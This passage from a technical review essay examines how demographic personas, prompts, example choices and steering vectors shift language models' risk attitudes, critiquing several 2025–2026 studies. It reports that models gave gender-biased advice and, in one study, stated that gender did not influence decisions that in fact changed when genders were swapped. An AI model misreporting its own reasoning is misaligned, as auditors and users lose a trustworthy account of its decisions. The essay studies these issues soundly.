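Liu and colleagues then trained Llama to prefer statements that matched each persona's supposed attitude. After the training, λ was 0.16 for the risk-seekers and 0.55 for the risk-averse, while the gains exponents were still nearly equal at 1.213 and 1.212. The task could therefore detect a difference over losses, so an insensitive measure doesn't explain why the untrained model had produced none, even with the attitude spelled out. Their explanation that the model failed to turn a description into choices holds up for losses, but it is unclear whether the model or the measure failed for gains. In the version published that November, they likewise report improvement only in the loss-related parameters.

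### Changing nothing but the gender

Two later experiments avoid the problem with the biographies by using very short personas. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-32B choose between gambles and sure amounts as Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her), 100 times per question. The gains exponent was 1.091 for both personas, and the other parameters differed by no more than 0.001.

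Here too, having a persona seemed to matter more than which one. The model's λ was 1.54 without a name and 0.80 with either name.

That drop is weak evidence, though, because the three parameters for losses were exactly 0.800, 0.600 and 0.700 under both names. Such round values suggest that the fitting routine stopped at a preset limit.

*Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested ten models from five companies, including GPT-5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek Reasoner. The gender prompts told the model only that it was a man or a woman. The test was a standard list of ten decisions between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first decision to 100% in the last, and a risk-neutral agent switches to the riskier option at the fifth. Each model went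 through the list 35 times per prompt.

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner were more risk-averse with female personas than with male ones. Grok 3 may show the opposite pattern, the Llama models varied, and the GPT models showed no gender effect. The paper presents these gaps in charts without giving numbers, so their size is hard to compare with gender differences in humans.

Mazyaki and colleagues also measured what they call the manipulability of risk aversion. They told each model to be highly cautious, then to be an adventurer who loves risk, and calculated the distance between its average answers under the two instructions. Most models' answers changed a lot. Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed, and it gave 138 unwanted answers in 450 requests. DeepSeek-chat became risk-seeking when told to avoid risk. Because a distance has no sign, a model can score high by doing the opposite of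 what it was told, as the researchers acknowledge.

This second measurement makes the null result for GPT-5 more informative than the one for Llama 3 8B, because the same list showed large shifts in most models. GPT-5's explanations for its choices were based on expected value, as those of the newer models in the previous section increasingly are. A female persona should have little effect on a model that chooses by calculation.

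Llama 3.1 8B's answers stayed close to the human average under most prompts, so it would score well on a test of resemblance to people in general even though it could not represent any particular person.

The closest evidence from 2026 concerns how models treat insurance claimants, not how they choose between gambles. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) reports no gender disparities in the claims decisions of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o, an older model, awarded $128 to $288 more to claimants of unspecified gender when the prompt included a name, and favoured non-binary claimants when it did not. These results fit the impression that crude gender effects have weakened in some newer models.

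### Simulation and caricature

A persona effect is realistic if it matches how people behave, and the human evidence on gender is mixed. Jia and colleagues list eight human studies. A Dutch study found women more risk-averse and more loss-averse than men, and a German one found that gender affects willingness to take risks, but an Indian study and a Danish one found no gender difference. More of the studies found a link between age and risk attitudes, in Denmark, Germany, Vietnam and the Netherlands, though not in India.

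Llama's labels do not fit this record. It labelled 24.5% of male personas and 94.5% of female personas risk-averse. If men's and women's attitudes followed bell curves of equal width, those shares would put the two averages 2.3 standard deviations apart, a wider gap than the one between men's and women's heights. A study of a few dozen people would detect a difference that large. Llama's overall share looks more reasonable than its split by sex. It labelled 59.5% of all personas risk-averse, and one of the listed studies found 66% in an American sample.

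A faithful simulation would reproduce the variation within each group as well as the difference between the averages. Most women's answers would overlap with most men's, and a researcher could check the simulated distribution against real answers to the same gambles. Llama's labels are a caricature, because they get the direction of the difference right but show far too little overlap. GPT-4 Turbo's small gender difference is at odds with the stereotype and with the human studies that find a gap. Claude 3 Opus's caution on behalf of sexual minorities has no clear human counterpart. Jia and colleagues note that human studies may find no such difference, but add that good samples are hard to obtain.

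*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models and people on identical tasks and finds that people's risk attitudes range from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while models cluster in a small part of that range. Personas could widen the models' range, but they may do so by making one trait define the whole character.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested people and language models in a game about racing to develop AI. The 341 people first completed a risk task for money, and their scores had almost no correlation with how often they later made the unsafe move (−0.015). But when models played, replacing the most cautious of six risk personas with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points.

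### When a shift harms the user

A caricature is mainly a scientific problem when a researcher asked for a simulation, but it becomes unfair treatment when a user wants advice and the model bases it on her gender or disability instead of her wishes. Suppose an adviser built on Llama invested as Llama did in the second task, with 63% in shares for men and 51% for women. If shares returned 8% a year and Treasury notes 3%, after 30 years a woman would have about 16% less than a man who had invested the same sum. Even if women were somewhat more cautious on average, that would not justify this loss for a woman who was no more cautious than a man.

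The persona experiments are only indirect evidence of this harm. Jia and colleagues told the models to imagine someone's risk preferences, which encourages them to generalise, whereas a user who mentions a disability while asking about pensions hasn't asked for generalisations. In a test closer to real use, *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues asked models to score the investment risk appetite of user profiles. The scores varied significantly with country and gender, which should not affect them.

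A model's own account of whether gender influenced its answer is unreliable, so an auditor has to swap the genders and compare the decisions. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested seven models on dilemmas in which two people favour different values. Each model's decisions sometimes changed when the two people's genders were swapped, and the models' self-reports frequently stated that gender had no influence.

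Mazyaki and colleagues see responsiveness to gender more favourably, because it helps an assistant represent its user. That argument works when a user asks the assistant to adopt a stated attitude, but it is much weaker when the assistant infers the attitude from a demographic label, because better information is usually available. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report from Rethink Priorities, considers how an agent could learn its user's attitude to risk. It favours evidence from people's actual behaviour and from their descriptions of their general attitude over their hypothetical choices between lotteries.

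## Roles, instructions and examples in the prompt

With a demographic label, the model has to infer a person's attitude to risk. Users and developers can be more direct by telling the model to be bold or cautious, describing a character whose boldness it has to infer, or showing it sample choices to imitate. Plain instructions easily shift the model's choices, but controlling the size of the shift is much harder.

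### Telling a model to be bold or cautious

Wang and colleagues gave six small open-weight models, all from 2024 or early 2025, a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to judge how much risk a client will tolerate. In one item, a game-show contestant chooses between $1,000 in cash (1 point), a 50% chance of $5,000 (2 points), a 25% chance of $10,000 (3 points) and a 5% chance of $100,000 (4 points). The models answered after neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, each worded in five ways.

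| Model | Cautious prompts | Neutral prompts | Aggressive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Scores on the questionnaire can range from 13 to 47, where 33 or more is high risk tolerance and 18 or less is low. The two instruction-tuned models' scores shifted across most of that range between the cautious and aggressive prompts. Scores changed less for the base models, which have no instruction tuning, and for the mathematical and reasoning models.

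Some of the smaller shifts may reflect more erratic answers rather than greater boldness. A model that picked its answers at random would score about 30, which counts as "above average" on the questionnaire, and the aggressive prompts brought the base Llama to 31.2 and the DeepSeek model to 31.4. Random answers cannot explain a score of 44.6 or the low scores after cautious prompts.

Even a very high score doesn't show that a model is risk-seeking. In the game-show item, the 5% chance of $100,000 has the highest expected value, $5,000, so a risk-neutral contestant would choose it and receive the top score.

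Most of the prompts were also role-plays, which makes it hard to tell what changed the answers. The aggressive roles included a start-up founder and a trader from the WallStreetBets forum. One cautious prompt described a parent whose college fund "absolutely must be there in 15 years". This prompt changed the purpose of the money as well as the tone, and a parent with a fixed bill to pay has a reason to avoid losses whatever their general attitude to risk.

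*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompts stated a risk attitude without giving the model a character to play. The risk-averse prompt told the model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, and the risk-seeking prompt put the price at $6. The models then took part in sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the item is worth to them should bid exactly that, whatever their risk attitude, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

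The prompts changed the bids, even though a real change in risk attitude would have made no difference in this setting. Average underbidding grew from 2.67 to 4.71 with the risk-averse prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, overbid by an average of 8.40 with the risk-seeking prompt. The models seem to have treated caution as bidding low and boldness as bidding high.

### Showing the model sample choices

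Wang and colleagues tested whether models can adopt a risk attitude from sample choices, which could in principle convey it more exactly than an adjective. They picked target utility functions, used them to generate choices between pairs of gambles, and put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt. They told the model to follow the risk attitude in the examples and tested it on new pairs. Agreement with the target did not improve when they added examples, changed the prompting strategy or switched models.

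Most examples give little information about how risk-averse an agent is, which is part of the difficulty. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 values a 50% chance of $100 at $38, and one with a = 0.02 values it at $28. Both would take a sure $45 over the gamble, and both would take the gamble over a sure $20. Their choices differ only when the sure amount is between $28 and $38. A model that saw only examples outside that range could learn that the agent is cautious, but not how cautious it is.

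The examples were also somewhat noisy because Wang and colleagues generated the choices with a random component. Even the true utility function predicted only 94% to 99.9% of them, depending on the target. The exceptions would mostly be choices between options of nearly equal utility, and the informative examples are also choices of this kind.

Fine-tuning on the same kind of choices worked much better, but it could draw on 10,000 questions instead of 40. The models also had at most 50 tokens for each answer, too few to work out a utility function before choosing. A current reasoning model could try to fit a curve to the examples first, so this negative result may not apply to it.

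### Why direction is easier to set than degree

An instruction such as "Be cautious" specifies which option a model should favour but, like uninformative examples, not how much average payoff it should give up for safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out a scale of seven system prompts, from an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty" to an equally absolute preference for the largest possible gain. A model can follow the prompts at either end without making any trade-off. The prompts in between use the words "mild" and "strong", and a mild preference for certainty could mean valuing the $100 coin flip at $47 or at $40.

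Stating a price in the prompt gives limited help, because it fixes only one point on the utility curve and the model has to supply the rest. Suppose a model pays $4 for the coin toss worth $0 or $10. If its caution is proportional to the stakes, it will pay $40 for a toss worth $0 or $100. If it has a CARA utility function, the same $4 implies a = 0.08, and it will pay only about $8 for the larger toss.

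In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced fear made Alibaba's Qwen3, which had been close to risk-neutral, more risk-averse over gains. The effects of such emotion prompts were usually large and hard to calibrate, and softer wording did not reliably reduce them.

The same problem appears in an experiment with eight short personas in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from December 2024, foraged for points at one of nine locations in a line. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4 and location 9 is worth 81, but a predator waits at the far end, and an attack takes away 10 points. The prompt does not give the probability of an attack, so the model has to learn it over 120 rounds.

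Okada and colleagues used each agent's choices to estimate a curvature, θ, between 0 and 1.5. A value of 1 means risk neutrality, and lower values mean risk aversion. Agents without a persona averaged 0.65, while people averaged 0.74.

| Persona, in brief | Average θ | Label in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe option | 0.00 | Not used |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans toward the safer option | 0.00 | Not used |
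| The best choice has the highest average payoff; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | Averse |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 | Not used |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | Neutral |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 | Risky |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.43 | Not used |
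| Taking risks for a larger reward is worthwhile; intends to go for the bold option | 1.46 | Not used |

The difference between "leans" and "intends" had almost no effect. Both cautious personas kept every agent at location 1 in every round, and all three bold ones produced a θ of about 1.4. The scale may hide some differences, since location 1 is the safest option and θ cannot exceed 1.5. But a model that merely leans toward safety should sometimes have tried location 2.

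### A "risk-averse" persona that asks for the highest average payoff

The persona that Okada and colleagues call risk-averse is actually risk-neutral. It describes an agent that favours the highest average payoff and tries to be neither bold nor cautious. They chose it for its fitted θ of 0.33 rather than for its meaning. They could not use the two personas that did call for caution, because agents with those personas never left location 1 and so gave them no variation to study.

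The persona told the model to seek the highest average payoff, but it also failed to raise that payoff. In the second half of the solo rounds, its agents earned an average of 7.70 points per round. Agents without a persona earned 11.62, and those with the risky persona earned 14.68, although the predator caught them in 58% of rounds. The task instructions already asked every agent, including those without a persona, to earn as many points as it could.

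One possible reason is that the instruction to weigh gains and losses evenly drew attention to the losses. Agents that stay near the start may also never discover how large the rewards are at farther locations. In that case, the low θ partly reflects what the agents believed about the predator, and the same persona might produce risk-neutral choices between gambles with stated probabilities. Either way, neither a persona's wording nor the label researchers give it reliably predicts its effect, so anyone using a persona has to measure the choices it produces in the task at hand.

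Having a partner also changed the agents' choices. In 60 further rounds, two agents chose locations separately, then foraged together at the midpoint. The more cautious agent in each pair moved about 0.67 locations toward its partner, and the bolder one moved about 0.36. In human pairs, the bolder member moved more. The setting therefore affects how bold an agent is, even when its persona stays the same.

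### Characters from which the model must infer an attitude

Personality descriptions usually don't mention risk. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, released in 2024, would infer an attitude to risk from the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt listed adjectives for one trait at one of nine levels. One prompt for low conscientiousness began "I'm very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible". The model then gave the smallest sum it would accept instead of each gamble, and the researchers fitted prospect theory parameters to its answers.

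Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral. Of the five traits, openness correlated most strongly with the gains exponent (0.63). The loss exponent also rose with openness, which means more risk-taking over gains and less over losses, as in some human studies. Loss aversion fell as openness rose (−0.55). Extraversion correlated more weakly with risk-taking over gains (0.28), and the other three traits had no statistically significant correlation with it.

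These correlations describe only the order of the prompts and don't measure the size of the shift. No level of any trait made GPT-4o risk-seeking over gains. Hartley and colleagues conclude that personality prompts alone are not enough to produce this attitude, although their introduction lists risk-seeking among the prompts' effects.

Okada and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared ways of writing a persona. Across five levels, Big Five descriptions moved Llama's average θ from 0.07 to 0.92, which is still risk-averse. Direct statements such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" moved it from 0.00 to 1.35. The comparison used only ten agents per level, but it suggests that a model shifts less when it has to infer risk tolerance from personality traits than when the prompt states it directly.

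The inference can also go in the wrong direction. In GPT-4-Turbo, the older model that Hartley and colleagues tested, higher openness was associated with less risk-taking over gains. Risk-taking rose with the openness level while the prompts used the same set of adjectives, but the pattern broke where they switched from terms such as "socially conservative" to their opposites. The model apparently responded to the intensity of each adjective without placing the two sets on a single scale.

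Many personas combine a character with an instruction. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as personas including a rich person with $10,000, who was told to avoid unnecessary risk, and a poor one with $50, who was told to take calculated risks. The poor persona's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich one's, and the model labelled its own strategy risk-seeking in 85% of the poor persona's rounds. The paper argues that this goes well beyond what the prompts prescribed, but because the instructions differed, the effect of poverty can't be separated from that of the instruction. Swapping the two instructions would help to separate them.

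### Whether a prompt changes the preference or the noise

A prompt can change how often a model gambles without changing what it prefers. Suppose a model chooses a sure $50 over a 50% chance of $100 in 90% of trials, and chooses the same gamble over a sure $30, also in 90% of trials. Its certainty equivalent is about $40. After a prompt to be bold, it chooses the sure $50 in only 60% of trials, so it gambles more often but still prefers the sure $50.

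The $50 question alone cannot show whether the model has become bolder or its choices have only become noisier. When the alternative is a sure $30, a bolder model, whose certainty equivalent has risen to about $48, should take the gamble in 98% of trials. A model that has only become noisier still has a certainty equivalent of $40 and should take that gamble in just 60%.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. In a simplified form, their model gives the probability of choosing option i from n options as:

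P(i) = (1 − ε) · exp(βQ_i) / Σ exp(βQ_j) + ε/n

This is the softmax formula, except that Q_i, the value of option i according to the agent's preferences, replaces the logit, and a share ε of choices are lapses, in which the agent picks at random. A higher precision, β, has the same effect as a lower temperature. The full version also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action.

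In these experiments, three open-weight models played games about public goods and shared resources, with personas that specified how much to care about their own money, other people's money, inequality and the environment. The data concern social and environmental preferences, and the formula for Q assumes risk neutrality over money, so the results bear on risk attitudes only by analogy.

The personas changed the estimated preferences. Abels and colleagues also fixed the preferences at the values each persona called for and fitted only the noise and the other behavioural parameters. In all three games, this predicted new choices less well than fitting the preferences too, so noise alone did not explain why the models departed from their instructions. Assuming almost perfect choices and fitting only the preferences also worked less well.

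The degree of a preference was again harder to set than its direction. The weight on inequality runs from −1 for an agent that seeks it to 1 for one that avoids it. In the games, personas with targets of −1 and 1 produced average estimates of −0.99 and 0.98, but a target of −0.5 produced only −0.27. Personas meant to put one third or one half of the weight on money put almost the same weight on it, 0.47 and 0.48. The weights also varied between games. A persona that cared only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

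Abels and colleagues caution that their method does not separate preferences from decision-making in a unique way, and they tested only one wording of each persona. Their method still separates the two better than most studies of gambles do. Okada and colleagues, for instance, fixed the precision of choices in advance, so a persona that made the agents more erratic could have appeared as a change in θ.

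A third possibility is that the prompt gives the model a rule to follow. *Humans Are More Diverse* interprets its risk personas this way, as strong instructions rather than evidence of a stable preference. Agents that stay at location 1 for 120 rounds fit that description. Offering the model very unequal options can help distinguish a rule from a preference. Even the CARA agent with a = 0.01 would flip the $100 coin rather than take a sure $5, but a model following a rule to choose the safe option would take the $5.

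Personality prompts may also change how a model uses the information it has. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compares models with contrasting "T" and "F" personality types on choices between gambles. In three of the four models, the T type chose options with less variable payoffs more often. Adding the expected payoffs to the prompt changed 82.5% of the T type's choices in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50% of the F type's. The expected payoffs follow from the probabilities and outcomes already given, so stating them should not change a settled preference between two gambles.

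## Steering vectors: how they are built and what they do to choices among gambles

Words such as "slightly" and "very" give a developer little control over how far a prompt shifts a model's choices. A steering vector has a multiplier that the developer can raise or lower by any amount. Vectors are therefore a promising way to set a risk attitude to a chosen degree, provided they change how the model weighs gambles and not just which answer letter it tends to print.

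### Adding a direction to the residual stream

At each layer of a transformer, the residual stream is a list of several thousand numbers, h. To steer the model, a programmer picks a layer and replaces h with

h′ = h + cv

Here v is the steering vector and c is the multiplier. The remaining layers then work from h′ instead of h.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, (0.2, 0.8), and the model computes the logit gap between the risky and the safe option by adding the first number to −0.5 times the second. The gap is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the model chooses the risky option 45% of the time. Now let v = (0.8, −0.6). At c = 2, h′ is (1.8, −0.4), the gap is 2.0 and the chance of the risky choice is 88%. At c = −2, h′ is (−1.4, 2.0), the gap is −2.4 and the chance is 8%.

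Each unit of c adds 1.1 to the gap because v points in almost the same direction as the readout (1, −0.5). A vector of the same length at right angles to the readout, about (0.45, 0.89), would not change the gap at any multiplier. In a real model, several layers usually lie between the added vector and the logits, so researchers have to measure the effect. The final readout also compares the letters A and B, so it equals "risky minus safe" only when the risky option is A.

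Researchers usually find v by contrasting the model's activations on paired inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the method with a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. The researcher gives the model the question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one. The researcher then records the activations at each letter, subtracts one set from the other and repeats this for 250 questions to build the vector. If each letter stands for the impatient answer equally often, the effect of the letters themselves largely cancels out.

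### Deriving a vector from the model's own choices

Zhu and colleagues built their steering vector for Gemma-2-9B from the model's own choices between gambles. Each gamble paid $100, $50 or nothing, with probabilities that differed between gambles. The model chose between two gambles, then between the one it had picked and a new one. They continued this chain for 3,000 choices and recorded which gamble the model picked each time.

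The surviving gambles form a sample of the model's preferences. Suppose each gamble x has a strength s(x), and the model picks y over x with probability s(y)/(s(x) + s(y)), which is the softmax rule with s as the exponential of utility. If one gamble has strength 3 and another has strength 1, then when the model compares them, the chain moves from the weaker to the stronger 75% of the time and from the stronger to the weaker 25% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends three times as long at the stronger gamble, because the moves in each direction balance only at that ratio.

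The same holds for any pair, provided that the chain is as likely to propose y when it is at x as it is to propose x when it is at y. If the chain visits each gamble in proportion to its strength, the flow from x to y is proportional to s(x)s(y)/(s(x) + s(y)). This expression is the same when x and y are swapped, so the flows cancel and the proportions stay constant. Statisticians call the technique Markov chain Monte Carlo. It relies on the model's choices following the softmax rule, and a bias toward option A would distort the map.

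Next, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to describe the appeal of single gambles in one word, and recorded its activations at each layer. They then used Lasso regression to predict a gamble's place on the preference map from those activations. Lasso fits weights to the data while penalising the sum of their absolute sizes, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights form the steering vector for that layer. Adding this vector to the residual stream raises the preference the regression predicts.

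They compared this choice-based vector with two others. To build a price-based vector, they asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble (its certainty equivalent) and regressed those prices on the same activations. To build a word-based vector, they took the average activations for 20 risk words and subtracted the average for 19 safety words.

That last baseline is weaker than it needed to be because its word lists put "loss", "danger" and "accident" with risk, and "gain" and "protection" with safety. The vector therefore partly points from good things to bad ones, and adding it could make the model more alert to harm instead of more willing to gamble. A vector built from bold and cautious answers to the same gambles, as in the $10 example, would have been a fairer baseline.

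The choice-based vector has a related problem. Anyone who likes money prefers a gamble with a higher chance of $100, so a preference map reflects how good the gambles are as well as how risky they are. A vector fitted to it may make gambles in general more appealing without changing how the model trades average payoff against risk. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma's map did not resemble what either expected utility theory or prospect theory predicts, so it is harder to say what attitude the vector represents.

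### What the vectors changed in Gemma

The first test used four choices between gambles. In one, option A was a 5% chance of $100 and option B was a sure $5. Zhu and colleagues applied each vector at different layers, with multipliers up to 900, and measured how much the probability of choosing the risky option differed between positive and negative steering. The choice-based vector worked best overall, and layers 39 to 41 were the most effective.

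In the second test, the model rated 150 everyday risks from 1 (not at all risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The risks included bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own. Steering towards risk seeking lowered the ratings, and steering the other way raised them. The layers where steering worked best were earlier in the network than those for choices. Zhu and colleagues compare this to psychological evidence that people perceive a situation before they decide how to act.

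They conclude that the vectors built from behaviour consistently beat the word-based one, but in their own statistics the word-based vector did better than the price-based one when they steered the ratings towards caution. The choice-based vector beat both in each direction, although it only slightly outperformed the price-based vector when they steered towards risk seeking.

In the third test, the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". With the choice-based vector at a multiplier of 900, it more often called risky acts "slightly risky" or "a minor offense", and at −900 it was more disapproving. It described riding a motorcycle as "a very exhilarating experience" at 900 and "not for everyone" at −900. With the price-based vector, at least one result was reversed, as the model called motorcycling "absolutely amazing" at the cautious setting.

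In the three tests, steering had effects well beyond the gambles used to build the vectors, but the tests did not all use the same vector. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate vector at each layer, then used the most effective layer for each of the first two tests and the final layer for the generated text. The choice-based and price-based vectors should represent the same attitude, but their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. At the early layers, at least one of them must have captured something other than a general attitude to risk.

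Reporting each method's effect at the layer where it was largest also overstates how well the method would work on new questions. With only four choices, the problem could be serious. The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of gambles and test it on another.

A repeat on the smaller Gemma-2-2B could not confirm the result for choices. That model took the risky option every time in all four, and the vectors had at most a negligible effect on its choices, though its ratings shifted as before. The evidence on choices therefore comes from a single model, released in 2024, and from a preference map with no prize above $100.

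### Steering towards a gamble or towards a letter

Option order matters even more for steering vectors than for prompts. Layers 39 to 41 are the last three of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, where little remains except to convert the residual stream into logits. A vector added this late favours the same letter in every prompt, regardless of which gamble that letter stands for. If the risky option is always A, a vector that favours A produces the same choices as one that favours risk.

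The steering prompt in Zhu and colleagues' appendix lists the gamble as A and the sure amount as B. If the other three choices used the same order, a preference for the letter A could explain the whole effect on choices. Even a small preference for one letter could decide the answer, because the gamble and the sure $5 have the same expected value. Reversing the options would test this explanation. The objection applies less to the results for ratings, because the answers were numbers and the best layers for steering were earlier in the model.

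*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem in an experiment on which of two tasks a model prefers. The researchers added a preference vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other, so the vector was tied to an option rather than a letter. They ran every pair in both orders. Steering at 6% of the stream's average size moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% with one sign to about 99% with the other, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The same design would work for a choice between two gambles.

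Random vectors matter as a control because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. In *CogBias* (2026), vectors built to reduce particular cognitive biases in Llama and Qwen models did no better than random ones. On average, a vector for one family of biases lowered the bias score almost as much in the other families (0.13) as in its own (0.14).

Ratings need a different check, since a vector might simply lower every number the model gives. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether a vector built from a money-sharing game also changed unrelated numerical answers. The vector raised the average investment in a separate trust game from 16.4% to 43.2% of the available sum, and reversing it cut the investment to 2.8%. The same vector hardly changed the numerical answers to three reasoning puzzles. An equivalent check for a risk vector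 would be to have the model rate something unrelated to risk, such as the size of animals, from 1 to 7.

### How finely a vector can set the shift

The best evidence for fine control comes from Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a choice between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of n tokens, and raised n until the model switched to the gamble. The unsteered model switched at about 125, which is mildly risk-averse, since a risk-neutral agent would switch at 100.

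To build the vector, Fan and colleagues recorded activations at layer 48 and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict from them whether the model would gamble. They used the probe's weights as the vector's direction. By adjusting the vector's multiplier, they could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

Prompts gave much coarser control over the same model. A "barely risky" persona had no effect, while a "slightly risky" one made the model gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. Adding worked examples with reasoning moved the switching point to between 97 and 101, whether the examples showed the gamble being chosen every time or never. The model apparently learned from the examples to calculate expected value rather than to copy the choices.

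Within the vector's range, only switching points from 50 to 200 tokens could represent a risk attitude. If the model switches at 30, it gives up a sure 50 for a gamble that pays at most 30. No level of risk seeking justifies this, because the sure amount is better however the coin lands. Below a switching point of 50, the vector has stopped the model from comparing payoffs sensibly. The "slightly risky" persona has the same fault.

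That range includes useful targets, such as the switch point of about 155 tokens for a CARA agent with a = 0.01 per token. However, matching that point doesn't by itself make the model a CARA agent, because an agent whose utility is the prize raised to the power 0.614 would switch there too. If the chance of winning fell from 50% to 5%, the second agent would still give up the sure 50 tokens for a prize of about 6,600, while the CARA agent would keep the 50 however large the prize. Fan and colleagues tuned the multiplier on the same coin flip they used to measure its effect, so their accuracy shows that the control is smooth but doesn't show that a setting carries over to other odds.

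Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tested whether a steered model still makes sensible comparisons. They used the same Gemma model as Zhu and colleagues and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a much longer list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, so each tends to respond to one concept. Chen and colleagues selected one of the 131,072 features, for risk aversion, and raised its value, which adds that feature's direction to the stream.

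As the feature's value rose, the probability of choosing a risky investment fell smoothly. Telling the model to be "1%", "2%" or "3%" more risk-averse made that probability jump suddenly. Chen and colleagues also offered the model two projects with identical risk, one of them worth more. A risk-averse investor should still take the better project, and the steered model did so at every strength they tried. The prompted model eventually chose the worse one as the instructions to be risk-averse grew stronger.

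This is a good test for any method of shifting risk attitudes, because it can show that a model has gone wrong in some other way. Chen and colleagues also found that the instructions changed many features besides risk aversion, and that the reversal coincided with weaker activity in features related to capital budgeting. They could calibrate the strength on one prompt and get similar results on related prompts. Fan and colleagues did not test whether this works for gambles.

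### Whether the effect carries over to other tasks

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of risk vectors. It covers nine ways of building vectors for four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models played two games that measured their behaviour. In one, the player turns over cards for points until a losing card appears or the player stops. In the other, the player earns money for each pump of a balloon until the balloon bursts. The models also answered two questionnaires about their personality and their willingness to take risks.

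The table gives the median effect of each family of vectors, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors with the same strength. Kocielnik and colleagues count an effect as real only if it is above 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
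| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

These results support Zhu and colleagues' main idea. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed behaviour far more than vectors built from descriptions, which failed in all 40 combinations of method, model and game. Applying the description vectors more strongly did not help. A developer who builds a "bold investor" vector from character sketches may therefore get a model that calls itself bold but makes the same choices as before.

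However, a vector built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, although both games are about when to stop taking risks. The models may have had largely separate directions for "turn over more cards" and "pump more". Neither would amount to a risk attitude, which should show up wherever there are gambles. Such vectors can still have strong effects within their task. *Interim research report: Mechanisms of awareness* describes how a single vector reproduced risky behaviour that fine-tuning had put into a model.

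The instructions appeared to affect both games and questionnaires, but mostly through their wording. Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of each vector that matched twelve superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The vectors built from instructions then kept 32% of their effect on the games, compared with 74% for the vectors built from choices.

Vectors for time preference seem to generalize more widely. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) steered the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off. They collected short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, such as what to consider when planning a project, and subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from those for the long-term answers. Then they asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or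 a larger sum later, with delays from an hour to ten years.

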